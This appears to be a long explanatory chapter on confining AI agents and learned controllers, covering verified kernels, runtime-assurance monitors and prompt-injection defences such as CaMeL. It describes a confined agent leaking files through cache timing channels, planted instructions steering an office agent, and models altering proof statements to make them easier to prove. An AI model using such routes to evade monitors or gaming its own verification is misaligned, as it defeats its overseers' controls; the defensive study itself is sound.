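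The proofs assume that the hardware works as described and that the boot code and a small amount of assembly code are correct. The 2009 proof also assumed that the C compiler, which translates the source code into machine instructions, was correct. Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed this assumption for one type of processor in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013) by checking the compiled kernel against its source. Devices that write directly to memory, such as many network cards, can bypass the kernel's checks unless additional hardware restricts them.

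The configuration also has to be correct. If an engineer accidentally gives the agent's partition a capability for the network card, the kernel will let the agent use the card, as its specification requires. The confidential file can then leave the company even though the proof is still valid.

The confidentiality proof does not cover *timing channels*. Two partitions may share the processor's cache, a small, fast memory. A program in one partition can slow down a program in the other by filling the cache, and the second program can detect the delay by timing its own work. A script in the agent's partition could use such delays to send a file's contents, bit by bit, to a cooperating program in a partition with network access. At only 100 bits per second, a 10,000-character document would take about 13 minutes to send.

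For the car, the concern is delay. The correctness proof shows that the kernel finishes every request, but not how soon. The safe following distance allows half a second for the entire response, so the designer needs a separate analysis of the longest time each step can take.

Hardware can enforce some limits too. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* describes a processor design in which programs access memory through capabilities instead of plain addresses. Each capability contains an address and the bounds of the region it gives access to, and the processor checks these bounds at every access. A one-bit tag marks genuine capabilities. The hardware clears the tag if a program overwrites a capability with ordinary data, so programs can't forge or widen capabilities, though they can narrow them. Existing C programs need few changes to run on this design.

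Researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI International proved that code on Morello, Arm's prototype of this design, cannot increase the capabilities available to it during normal execution. Their proof covers the definition of the processor's instructions, so an error in a particular chip could still break the property.

### A helicopter under attack

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, exposed seL4 to attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. One of the test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt its onboard computer's software on seL4, with the critical functions in partitions separate from a Linux system that handled the camera. Professional hackers then received full control of the Linux partition and tried to reach the rest of the helicopter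 from there.

Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* reports that a flight control system withstood repeated attempts to gain unauthorised control, and that experienced hackers with direct, privileged access to software almost always find a way in.

This experiment is a good model for testing the confinement of an AI agent because it assumed that attackers already controlled the untrusted part. One team's failed attack proves little by itself, as Anderson pointed out about his tiger teams. But here the proof gives a reason for the failure, and the attack tested some of the proof's assumptions, such as the configuration. Neither the proof nor the attack covers harmful messages sent through a permitted channel. An agent confined by seL4 can still ask the mail monitor to send the confidential file, and the monitor has to recognise the request and refuse it.

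### Bugs in verified software

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang, Xi Wang and Arvind Krishnamurthy report 16 bugs in three verified *distributed systems*, programs that run on several servers and must keep their data consistent when some of the servers fail. Eleven bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network. For example, a server could crash when a message was too large for one network packet. Three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One tool could report success when the program that checks the proof had crashed. The researchers found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered.

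In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr reported a similar pattern in CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. The proof took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The researchers wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. A compiler that disagreed with the others was probably wrong.

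Csmith found more than 325 previously unknown bugs across all the compilers. In CompCert, it found wrong translations in the first stage, which the proof did not cover at the time. It also found two cases in which CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the mathematical model of the processor left out this limit. The next program in the chain rejected these instructions, so they did no damage. After CompCert's developers fixed the bugs, about six processor-years of testing found no further wrong translations, a record no other compiler in the study matched.

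These studies are good evidence that proofs work within their scope, and that testers of verified software should begin at the limits of what was proved. More recent cases fit this pattern. *who watches the watchers* describes a 156-byte ZIP file that crashes lean-zip, a program with proofs about how it compresses and decompresses data. The file lists the size of its contents as several exabytes, and lean-zip tries to reserve that much memory. Nobody had verified the part of lean-zip that reads the listed size.

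The developers of some cryptographic software said one of their bugs was in "an unverified wrapper around HACL* code". HACL* is a verified library. Symbolic Software (2026), which is in dispute with these developers, criticises them for not mentioning a more serious bug. A 32-bit counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the software starts to reuse numbers that must be different for each message it encrypts. With one common encryption method, this lets an attacker forge messages.

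The office agent's monitor probably has such edges too. In the monitor that Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues built, they would be in the Python code that passes each tool call to the verified core.

### Proofs written by language models

At half a person-day per line, proving a 10,000-line monitor correct would take one person more than 20 years. Kleppmann explains that for most software, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of a proof, partly because users bear the cost of the bugs. He predicted in December 2025 that language models would change this, since a proof checker can reject any faulty proofs they write.

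*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) already provided some evidence for this. It tested language-model agents on 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems, including an operating system and a storage system. The best agent completed over 80 percent of the tasks, averaging 7.2 minutes per task. Agents also proved 33 statements about the operating system that human experts had not yet finished proving. But the tasks were easier than verifying a system from scratch, because people had already written a complete specification for each one and broken the proof into intermediate results, which the agents were given.

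In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in verification, reported proofs about existing programs on a much larger scale. They started from *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. Anthropic's model Claude converted 239 such tests, for 123 open-source libraries, into formal statements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property, which is essentially that

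for every input of less than 64 MB, the program exits normally,

meaning without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote the proofs, and a conventional proof checker called Rocq checked them.

These proofs concern compiled machine code, so they don't depend on a compiler. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions.

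While attempting the proofs, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed. One was a security hole in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions another, in an image decoder, that appears only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

The guarantee holds only for programs that do one thing at a time, are self-contained in a single file, and run on a RISC-V processor in a mathematical model of Linux. A mail monitor that handles several requests at once would not qualify. Never crashing is also a weak property, since a monitor that approves every email can have it. Claude proved a stronger property for zlib, a compression library in the Linux kernel, by showing that the code follows the published standard.

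In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, a system in which AI agents write proofs under human guidance, produced a proof of more demanding properties for libsignal, the library that encrypts messages for the Signal app. Libnanews' *Signal* lists confidentiality, authentication and recovery after certain compromises among these properties. If a thief copies the keys from someone's phone, messages sent before the theft should stay secret, and so should later ones once the two phones have agreed on new keys, unless the thief still has access.

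This proof, too, is about the compiled code. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, agents wrote about 1.2 million lines to reason about the protocol and another 5.3 million to connect it to the machine instructions. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines that people must trust, which contain the specifications and the machine description. It also assumes that the basic cryptographic functions work as their contracts state. It does not cover the rest of the app, so it would still be valid if someone added code that copied messages before encrypting them.

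ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged one percent of the code for people to examine. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that Signal's earlier verification work sped up the analysis, and that Google has not disclosed the cost. The researchers found no new vulnerabilities. They also put two previously fixed bugs back into the code, and the system proved each altered version insecure, which is encouraging but a very small test.

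These accounts of effort and of bugs found come from the developers themselves. The proofs can be judged more independently, because anyone who has the files can run a checker on them, and DeepMind is publishing its specifications and proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean, the checker DeepMind used, has had bugs. However, programmers have written its small core several times in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in every version. An outsider therefore hardly needs to trust either company about whether the proofs are valid, but it is much harder to judge whether the statements they prove are the right ones.

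### Why cheap proofs make specifications the difficult part

DeepMind's researchers write that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a similar experience. Its team used Claude to turn the proofs in a paper about a cryptographic protocol into proofs a computer could check. Most of the team's work went into the definitions and statements, which they reviewed over dozens of rounds. The project took people about one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with the ten times that is common.

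A proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Suppose a company's addresses end in "acme.com", and the specification of its mail monitor defines an outside address as one that does not. If an attacker registers "notacme.com", the monitor treats addresses there as internal and sends a confidential file to one of them. A language model could quickly prove that the monitor follows this specification. Only someone who examines the definition, or tests it with tricky addresses, will notice the mistake.

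People who write proofs by hand spend months with a specification and have many chances to notice that it is wrong. If a model writes the proof overnight, they lose these chances unless they set aside time to review the specification, which can be long. The tasks that Yang, Neamtu and colleagues collected averaged 496 lines of specification and 50 lines of proof, not counting the proofs of intermediate results.

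A model may also change the statement to make it easier to prove, or assume what it can't prove. Yang, Neamtu and colleagues prohibited both and gave their agents a program that checks for them. A designer who has a model verify the mail monitor should likewise keep the specification where the model can't edit it.

Kleppmann expects specifications to require expertise and careful thought, but considers them vastly easier to write than proofs. He is probably right for properties that are much the same for every program, such as not crashing, which is why Anthropic and Theorem could use existing fuzz tests. Proving the absence of crashes and memory errors is valuable for the trusted base, since attackers commonly use memory errors to take over programs. But no existing test defines what counts as confidential at a particular company, or who counts as an outsider. If models can do the crash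 and memory proofs for the whole trusted base, the designer can spend most of the human effort on these definitions.

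## Putting a verified fallback around an unverified controller

A mail monitor can refuse a request and leave everything as it was, but a car approaching a stopped lorry keeps moving while its monitor rejects commands, so it needs a second controller that can take over at once. Lui Sha described the standard arrangement, the *Simplex architecture*, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). An unverified controller normally drives the car, and a simple, verified fallback controller can stop it. A verified monitor keeps checking whether the fallback could still stop the car, and a switch connects one of the two controllers to the throttle and brakes.

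*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers originally used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *GURU* (2026) traces Simplex's later use in flight control and spacecraft. Zheng and colleagues propose using Simplex to supervise foundation models in vehicles and robots.

### When to switch

Suppose the lorry is x metres ahead, the car drives at speed v, and the fallback brakes at b = 5 m/s². The car then needs v²/(2b) to stop, which is 10 m at a speed of 10 m/s. If the monitor waited until the lorry was dangerously close, it would switch too late. It has to switch while the fallback can still prevent the collision. Let S be the set of states in which it can:

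S = all (x, v) with x ≥ v²/(2b).

(The safe following distance defines a similar set for a moving car ahead.) At each step, the monitor predicts the state the car would reach by the next step under the unverified controller's command. If that state is in S, the monitor passes the command to the car; otherwise the fallback brakes.

The safety proof is an induction over the steps. Suppose the car is in S at step n. If the monitor accepts the command, the car is in S at step n + 1, because the monitor accepts only commands that keep the car in S. If the monitor rejects the command, the fallback brakes, and braking from a state in S always leads to another state in S. A car that starts in S therefore stays in S, and no state in S is a collision.

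If the monitor checks ten times a second and the car travels at a steady 10 m/s, the car moves one metre between checks. When the car is 11.5 m from the lorry, it will be 10.5 m away at the next check, which leaves enough room to stop. When it is 10.5 m away, another step would leave only 9.5 m, which is too little, so the fallback brakes and the car stops half a metre short of the lorry.

The proof does not depend on any assumption about the unverified controller, so it remains valid if developers retrain the controller or replace it with a network a thousand times larger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2022) presents this as a main advantage of runtime assurance, but does not treat runtime assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the controller.

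Finding S is easy for a car on a straight road, but for systems with many variables, the known methods are slow or find only a small part of S. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state while the system is running. The simulation can end once it reaches a state already known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. This works for more complicated systems, but the prediction becomes less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

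### Checking each fallback plan at run time

Some of the best controllers are hard to verify, even as fallbacks. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't need a verified fallback controller, because the monitor always stores one complete plan that it has already checked.

At each step, the unverified controller proposes a command. A second controller, also unverified, adds commands to make a plan that starts with the proposal and ends safely, for example "hold the speed for a tenth of a second, then brake to a stop and stay there". The monitor checks the whole plan by simulation or, if the system's behaviour is uncertain, by computing all the states the system could reach. If the new plan is safe, it replaces the stored one. If the new plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the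 monitor carries out the next command of the stored plan.

The system starts with a safe plan, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. By induction, the stored plan is safe at every step, even if both controllers produce nonsense. The planner is no longer part of the trusted base, but the checking program and the model it uses to predict the system's motion still are.

A monitor that rejected every new plan would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues proved a second theorem, which gives conditions under which the monitor never interferes. Every command the unverified controller issues must leave some safe plan available, the planner must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor must accept every safe plan. Few real systems will meet all three conditions, but engineers can use them to find out why a monitor intervenes too often.

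In one simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft flew across a circle to the opposite side, guided by neural networks meant to prevent collisions. With the networks alone, two aircraft collided. With the monitor, all 15 crossed in a pattern that resembled a roundabout and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

Such checks take computing time, and Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) that they may not finish in time on the small computers in vehicles and robots. In the design of Mehmood and colleagues, a late check interrupts the unverified controller's work, but it does not endanger the system as long as the monitor can reliably abandon the check.

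### Shields for reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest reward. Some of those errors can cause damage if it learns on a real vehicle. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed using a conventional program to compute, before training begins, which actions can never lead to a safety violation. The result, called a *shield*, either gives the learner a list of permitted actions or replaces a forbidden action after the learner has chosen it.

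For example, we can divide the road to the lorry into cells. In each step the car can raise its speed by one, keep it, or lower it by one, and it then moves that many cells. The program starts with the collisions and works backwards. With no free cells left and a speed of two, even braking moves the car one cell forward into the lorry, so this state is lost. A state with two free cells and a speed of three is lost too, because braking leads to that first lost state and anything else causes a collision at once. The program continues until it finds no more lost states.

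The shield then forbids every action that leads to a lost state. With three free cells and a speed of two, the car may brake or keep its speed, but it may not accelerate. If other drivers can react, a state is lost when, whatever our car does, they can respond in a way that leads to a collision or another lost state. Finding the lost states then means solving a game against the worst possible opponents.

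A shield forbids only actions after which the opponents could force a violation, so it leaves the learner as much freedom as the model allows. But the program that computes the shield has to go through the states in advance, and there may be too many. Ten variables with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ states. Designers therefore compute shields for simplified models, and the guarantee depends on whether the simplified model includes everything the real environment can do.

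A common alternative to shielding is to penalize unsafe actions in the reward. Hobbs and colleagues note that this gives no guarantee during operation and that the penalties are hard to balance against the other rewards. But if a shield silently replaces a learner's forbidden actions during training, the learner never experiences their consequences and may keep choosing them, so the shield has to stay in place afterward.

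### Control barrier functions

The Simplex monitor in the example does nothing until the last moment and then brakes fully. A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its boundary. For the car, it can be the distance that would be left over after an emergency stop:

h = x − v²/(2b)

At 15 m from the lorry and 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², h is 15 − 10 = 5 m. The filter requires that

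dh/dt ≥ −h.

The spare distance h may shrink by at most 5 m per second when it is 5 m, and by at most 1 m per second when it is 1 m. Under this rule, h is always at least h(0)·e⁻ᵗ, so it never reaches zero if it starts above zero.

Let a be the car's acceleration. The distance x changes at the rate −v, and v changes at the rate a, so

dh/dt = −v − (v/b)·a = −10 − 2a.

The condition −10 − 2a ≥ −5 gives a ≤ −2.5 m/s². If the learned controller commands the car to hold its speed or accelerate, the filter makes the car brake at 2.5 m/s². If the controller commands braking at 4 m/s², the filter changes nothing. In general, the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the controller's. If a vehicle can both steer and brake, the computer finds this command by solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

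The distance x alone would not work as h, because its rate of change is −v, which the controller can't alter instantly. The filter also needs a permitted command in every state in the safe set. Here full braking is always permitted, since a = −5 makes dh/dt zero.

The designer can also choose how early the filter acts. With the condition above, it starts to slow a car travelling at 10 m/s when the lorry is 20 m away. With dh/dt ≥ −5h, it starts at 12 m and brakes more abruptly.

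Several conditions together may leave no permitted command. If the lorry ahead requires a ≤ −2.5 and a car close behind requires a ≥ −2, no acceleration satisfies both. Jäger and colleagues criticise barrier filters for being based only on the present moment, since a small correction now can lead to such a conflict later. They add that the optimisation problem is hard to solve within a fixed time for some kinds of vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a fallback controller for cases in which the filter finds no solution.

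The safety proofs for Simplex and barrier filters both assume that the car can brake at a given rate, here 5 m/s². If it can't, the proof is still valid, but its assumption is false and the car may crash. Suppose the car is exactly at the boundary, 10 m from the lorry at 10 m/s, and the fallback or filter orders full braking. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop, so it hits the lorry at √(10² − 2·4·10) ≈ 4.5 m/s, or 16 km/h.

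A filter that acts early sometimes hides such an error. If the car starts at 15 m and brakes only as hard as dh/dt ≥ −h requires, it never needs more than about 3.9 m/s², so the weak brakes would happen to be just strong enough, though the guarantee does not ensure this. Engineers can design for weak brakes by using b = 4 in the formula, or by requiring the condition to hold for every value of the unknown quantities within stated limits.

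### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-known system of this kind in regular use is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has protected human pilots since 2014. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which may happen when a pilot becomes disoriented or loses consciousness in a tight turn. Auto GCAS takes over in such cases. The pilot is the unverified controller, and the fallback is a single manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, then pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

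The computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now. It compares the path with a stored terrain map, adds a safety margin, and takes over when the two meet. It returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio when the system pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

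Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports a newer figure from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, whose Israel head said in December 2026 that the system had saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

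The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off, and they would then lose its protection. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain before the last moment when pulling up could still prevent a crash. An alert pilot would already have acted by then, so the activation is not a nuisance. The published totals count saves but not unnecessary activations, so they don't show how well the system keeps to this limit in service.

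These saves are strong evidence that a simple fallback and a late switch can work outside the laboratory, although the counts come from organisations that helped develop the system. They are weaker evidence about learned controllers, because a badly trained network might bring the aircraft to the edge of the safe set every few seconds, which a pilot rarely does.

### Experiments with learned controllers

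Jäger and colleagues tested Simplex on a wheeled robot that follows a path, as a delivery robot might. The unverified controller was a network trained to imitate recorded driving, and the fallback was a standard path-following method. The state was the robot's distance from the path and its heading error.

Jäger and colleagues were mainly concerned with the size of the set S. A single set that is valid for every speed and every bend has to allow for the worst combination, so it is small, and the monitor switches to the fallback early. They instead computed many sets in advance, each for a narrow range of conditions, and the monitor combines these into a set that fits the current situation. The monitor can also choose among several fallbacks, but alternating too quickly between two controllers that are each stable may make the system unstable. One remedy is to keep each fallback active for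 a minimum time.

The researchers tested the design in two kinds of simulation and then on the physical robot. They report that the robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and that the monitor protected it from the learned controller's errors. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to reach a decision and 4.13 at most, which was less than a tenth of the time between two commands. The slowest decision took almost 150 times as long as the average, and testing does not prove that no decision will take longer. A designer who needs a guarantee has to analyse the program's worst-case running time or make sure that a late decision triggers the fallback.

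Nesti and colleagues focused on isolating the learned controller from the monitor. They ran the neural network under Linux in one partition of a single chip and put the monitor, the fallback and the connections to sensors and motors in another. A *hypervisor*, a small program that lets several operating systems share one computer, kept the partitions separate, as seL4 did in the helicopter. The monitor can treat a late output from the network like a wrong one and switch to the fallback.

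Nesti and colleagues tried the design on a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright and on a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. Both times, the fallback handled the network's unsafe behaviour, but the two results support different claims. For the pendulum, they calculated a set of states from which the fallback can recover. For the rover, they found it too difficult to write equations covering every dangerous situation, so they limited its speed and its distance from obstacles instead. Such limits may work well, but the induction has no starting set S without a proof that the rover can always stop within them.

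### The cost of switching early

Every uncertainty makes S smaller. If the designer assumes braking of 4 m/s² instead of 5, a car travelling at 10 m/s has to start braking 12.5 m from the lorry, and a car at motorway speed has to start at 78 m instead of 62.5 m. Allowances for measurement errors, slow computers and wet roads add to these distances. A monitor with generous allowances for all of them will often stop a car that was in no danger, which annoys the passengers and can cause a collision from behind.

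Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how much the fallback restricts the system by how long it is in control, how strongly it changes the commands, how close to the boundary it acts, and how large S is. The first measure is especially useful for a learned controller because it shows how much the system relies on the simple verified controller instead of the expensive network. If the fallback drives for half of the trip, the network drives for only the other half.

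The timing of the switch back to the network also matters. After one step of braking, the car is slower and may be back inside S. If the monitor hands control back at once and the network accelerates again, the car will jerk between braking and accelerating. This does not violate the safety proof, but it wears out the brakes. The monitor can avoid this by waiting until there is distance to spare or, like Auto GCAS, until the danger has passed.

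Researchers disagree about whether barrier filters prevent this kind of rapid alternation. Hobbs and colleagues say they do, because the filters' corrections change smoothly. Jäger and colleagues consider it a weakness of barrier filters and a reason to prefer Simplex. Both are probably right under different conditions. The correction is smooth in the mathematical model, but noisy measurements near the boundary can make a real filter turn on and off repeatedly.

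Another way to avoid needless switching is to let the fallback and the unverified controller communicate. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites earlier work in which the fallback passed information to the unverified controller, which could then stay away from the boundary. The fallback must not depend on information from the unverified controller unless the monitor checks it first.

### Several fallbacks at once

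A real vehicle faces more than one hazard, and each may need its own fallback. ASTM International's standard practice F3269 covers runtime assurance for unmanned aircraft. Its first version followed the Simplex design, and the second also allows filters. It describes a design with several fallbacks side by side, for example one each for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones.

Two fallbacks can each be correct and still conflict. An aircraft that climbs to avoid a hill may enter a no-fly zone. One system described by Hobbs and colleagues deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, even though the aircraft may then cross the other boundary. The proof for the no-fly zone therefore holds only while no other fallback is active. A single fallback that handles all the hazards together can often find a better manoeuvre, but it is much more expensive to develop.

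One component's fallback sometimes depends on another's. When the rover that Phan and colleagues designed turns back to recharge, its planner relies on the steering component to keep the energy used on the return trip within a limit. Only the steering component's fallback guarantees this limit, so the two components have to switch to their fallbacks together.

### Wrong measurements, missing refuges and unfinished trips

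The induction is about the car's true state, but the monitor has only an estimate of that state. If the network overestimates the gap in fog, a monitor that relies on the same network will switch to the verified fallback too late. A separate sensor, such as radar, helps if it does not fail under the same conditions as the camera. *Synergistic Simplex* applies the architecture to perception itself, combining a learned method with a simpler, verifiable one.

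If the navigation system wrongly reported that an upright aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS's recovery manoeuvre could roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the equipment it depends on and does not act if it detects a failure. This prevents a harmful manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection while the failure lasts.

The fallback also needs somewhere safe to go. A car can usually stop, but a standstill in the fast lane of a motorway is safe only with respect to the lorry ahead. An aeroplane can't stop at all. It can fly in a holding circle, but only until it runs out of fuel. And a driver who cuts in too closely puts the car outside S, where the proof does not apply. (The office agent is better off, since it can nearly always refrain from sending an email.)

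The proof also doesn't guarantee that the car ever arrives, because a car that stops at the first sign of doubt and stays there still satisfies the proven property. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most work on runtime assurance protects the vehicle but not its mission. Its framework therefore also checks whether a high-level command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget.

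Phan and colleagues took a similar step with their rover, which has to visit all its destinations within a set time. The deadline lets a monitor enforce this requirement, as long as there is a fallback that can complete the trip and the monitor switches to it while enough time remains. Such a fallback is much harder to build than one that only has to brake, because it must do the whole job, if more slowly.

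## Limiting what a language-model agent can do

The office agent needs no fallback controller because refusing to send an email rarely does harm. The hard part is choosing what to refuse. An agent with too much freedom will leak the confidential file when it opens the wrong document, but employees will stop using an agent that refuses too much.

The designer should assume that outsiders can send the company's employees mail and calendar invitations, and that the agent will obey any instruction these messages contain.

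### Removing access

An outsider's instruction can make an agent leak a file only if the agent reads text from outsiders, has access to confidential data, and can send data out. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the leak.

Many office tasks need only two of the three. To summarise customers' complaints, the agent must read outside mail and perhaps internal files, but it only needs to show the summary to an employee. To send the quarterly figures to the auditors, it needs a confidential file and the mail tool, but it doesn't need to read anything an outsider wrote. The designer can therefore give each task its own set of tools. In one simple version, the model chooses the tools for a task before it reads any data, and a conventional program disables all the others until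 the task is finished.

The mail tool is rarely the only way an agent can send data out. A web search sends the search terms to another company, and a picture in the agent's answer may cause the employee's computer to contact an outside server. The designer therefore has to block all network connections by default and allow only those on a list. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes OpenShell, an NVIDIA program that runs agents in sandboxes and checks their outgoing requests. Its rules can limit access within a service, for example by letting an agent read from it but not write to it. According to NVIDIA, OpenShell enforces its rules from outside the agent's environment and protects credentials. Protecting credentials matters because an agent that has the mail server's password may be able to send mail without the mail tool.

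Some ordinary requests need all three capabilities. An office agent told to "reply to this email with the information the sender is requesting" must read an outsider's text, search internal files and write back.

### Six design patterns and what they give up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model. They ask instead which restricted agents would still be useful. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted data, that data must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six ways to build agents that follow this principle.

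| Pattern | How the agent works | What it gives up | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | It picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Every task that is not on the list | Nothing, if it is in the data |
| Plan, then execute | It fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Changing course after seeing a result | Alter what the calls contain, such as the text of an email |
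| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns, for example, only "yes" or "no" | Tasks that don't divide up by document | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted data | Tasks in which the planner has to see the data | Falsify what the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | It writes a program that calls the tools and the model without tools | Tasks that it can't program in advance | Falsify the data that the program handles |
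| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on the exact request | Influence the first step, if it is in the request |

For example, an employee may ask the office agent to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounting department. An agent that reads all the files itself might follow an instruction in one of them to send other files elsewhere. With the map-reduce pattern, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can then at most be sent to accounting as an invoice, which its author could also have achieved with a fake invoice.

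Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include an email and calendar assistant, much like the office agent, among their ten case studies. They argue that fixing the plan in advance reduces such an assistant's usefulness only slightly, because what outsiders write should rarely affect which actions it takes or in what order. The plan does have to allow for repetition, because a request such as "Notify my regular collaborators that I will be on vacation" may require three emails or thirty, to people the agent has yet to identify.

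But a fixed plan does not protect the file. If the plan is to read an outsider's email, search for the information and reply, the outsider's text can still influence what the agent searches for and what it puts in the reply. The dual-model pattern has the same weakness, since the model that drafts the reply has read both the outsider's text and the company's data. Both patterns control which actions the agent takes, but to keep the file inside the company, the system must also track the data in each action.

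### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, a system that does this, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL extends the dual-model pattern that Willison had proposed two years earlier, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). In the main example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

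A *privileged* model sees only this request. It turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, roughly as follows:

```
notes    = find_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's email address", notes)
name     = ask_quarantined_model("document Bob requested", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(address, document)
```

The program is complete before any model reads the notes, so nothing in the notes can add a step to it. An interpreter, which is conventional software, then carries out the steps in order. In the second and third steps, it passes the notes to a *quarantined* model, which has no tools and must answer in a prescribed form, such as an email address. The privileged model never receives these answers.

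If an attacker has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the last step will send the document there. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in Willison's original design, and he agrees with them.

CaMeL therefore attaches labels to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it. If the interpreter computes z from x and y, then

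sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

So z counts as untrusted if x or y does, and only people who may read both x and y may read z. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. For the office agent, the policy could allow an email to go only to people who may read everything in it.

Suppose the document is open to all employees, and Bob is one of them. If the notes are genuine, his address passes the check and the interpreter sends the email. If the quarantined model returns an outsider's address, the check fails because the outsider is not among the document's readers. The attacker might instead change the name of the document to that of another one Bob is allowed to read. The check then passes and Bob gets the wrong document, but nothing has left the company. If Bob is an outsider, the policy can require the interpreter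 to ask the user before it sends anything to an address that came from the notes.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated mail, chat, banking and travel accounts, with instructions planted in the data that the agent reads. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. For a typical task, it used a little under three times as many tokens. Companies pay by the token, so this adds considerable cost, although the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper because its work is easier. Willison adds that the quarantined model could run on the user's own computer, so the provider of the privileged model would never see the company's data.

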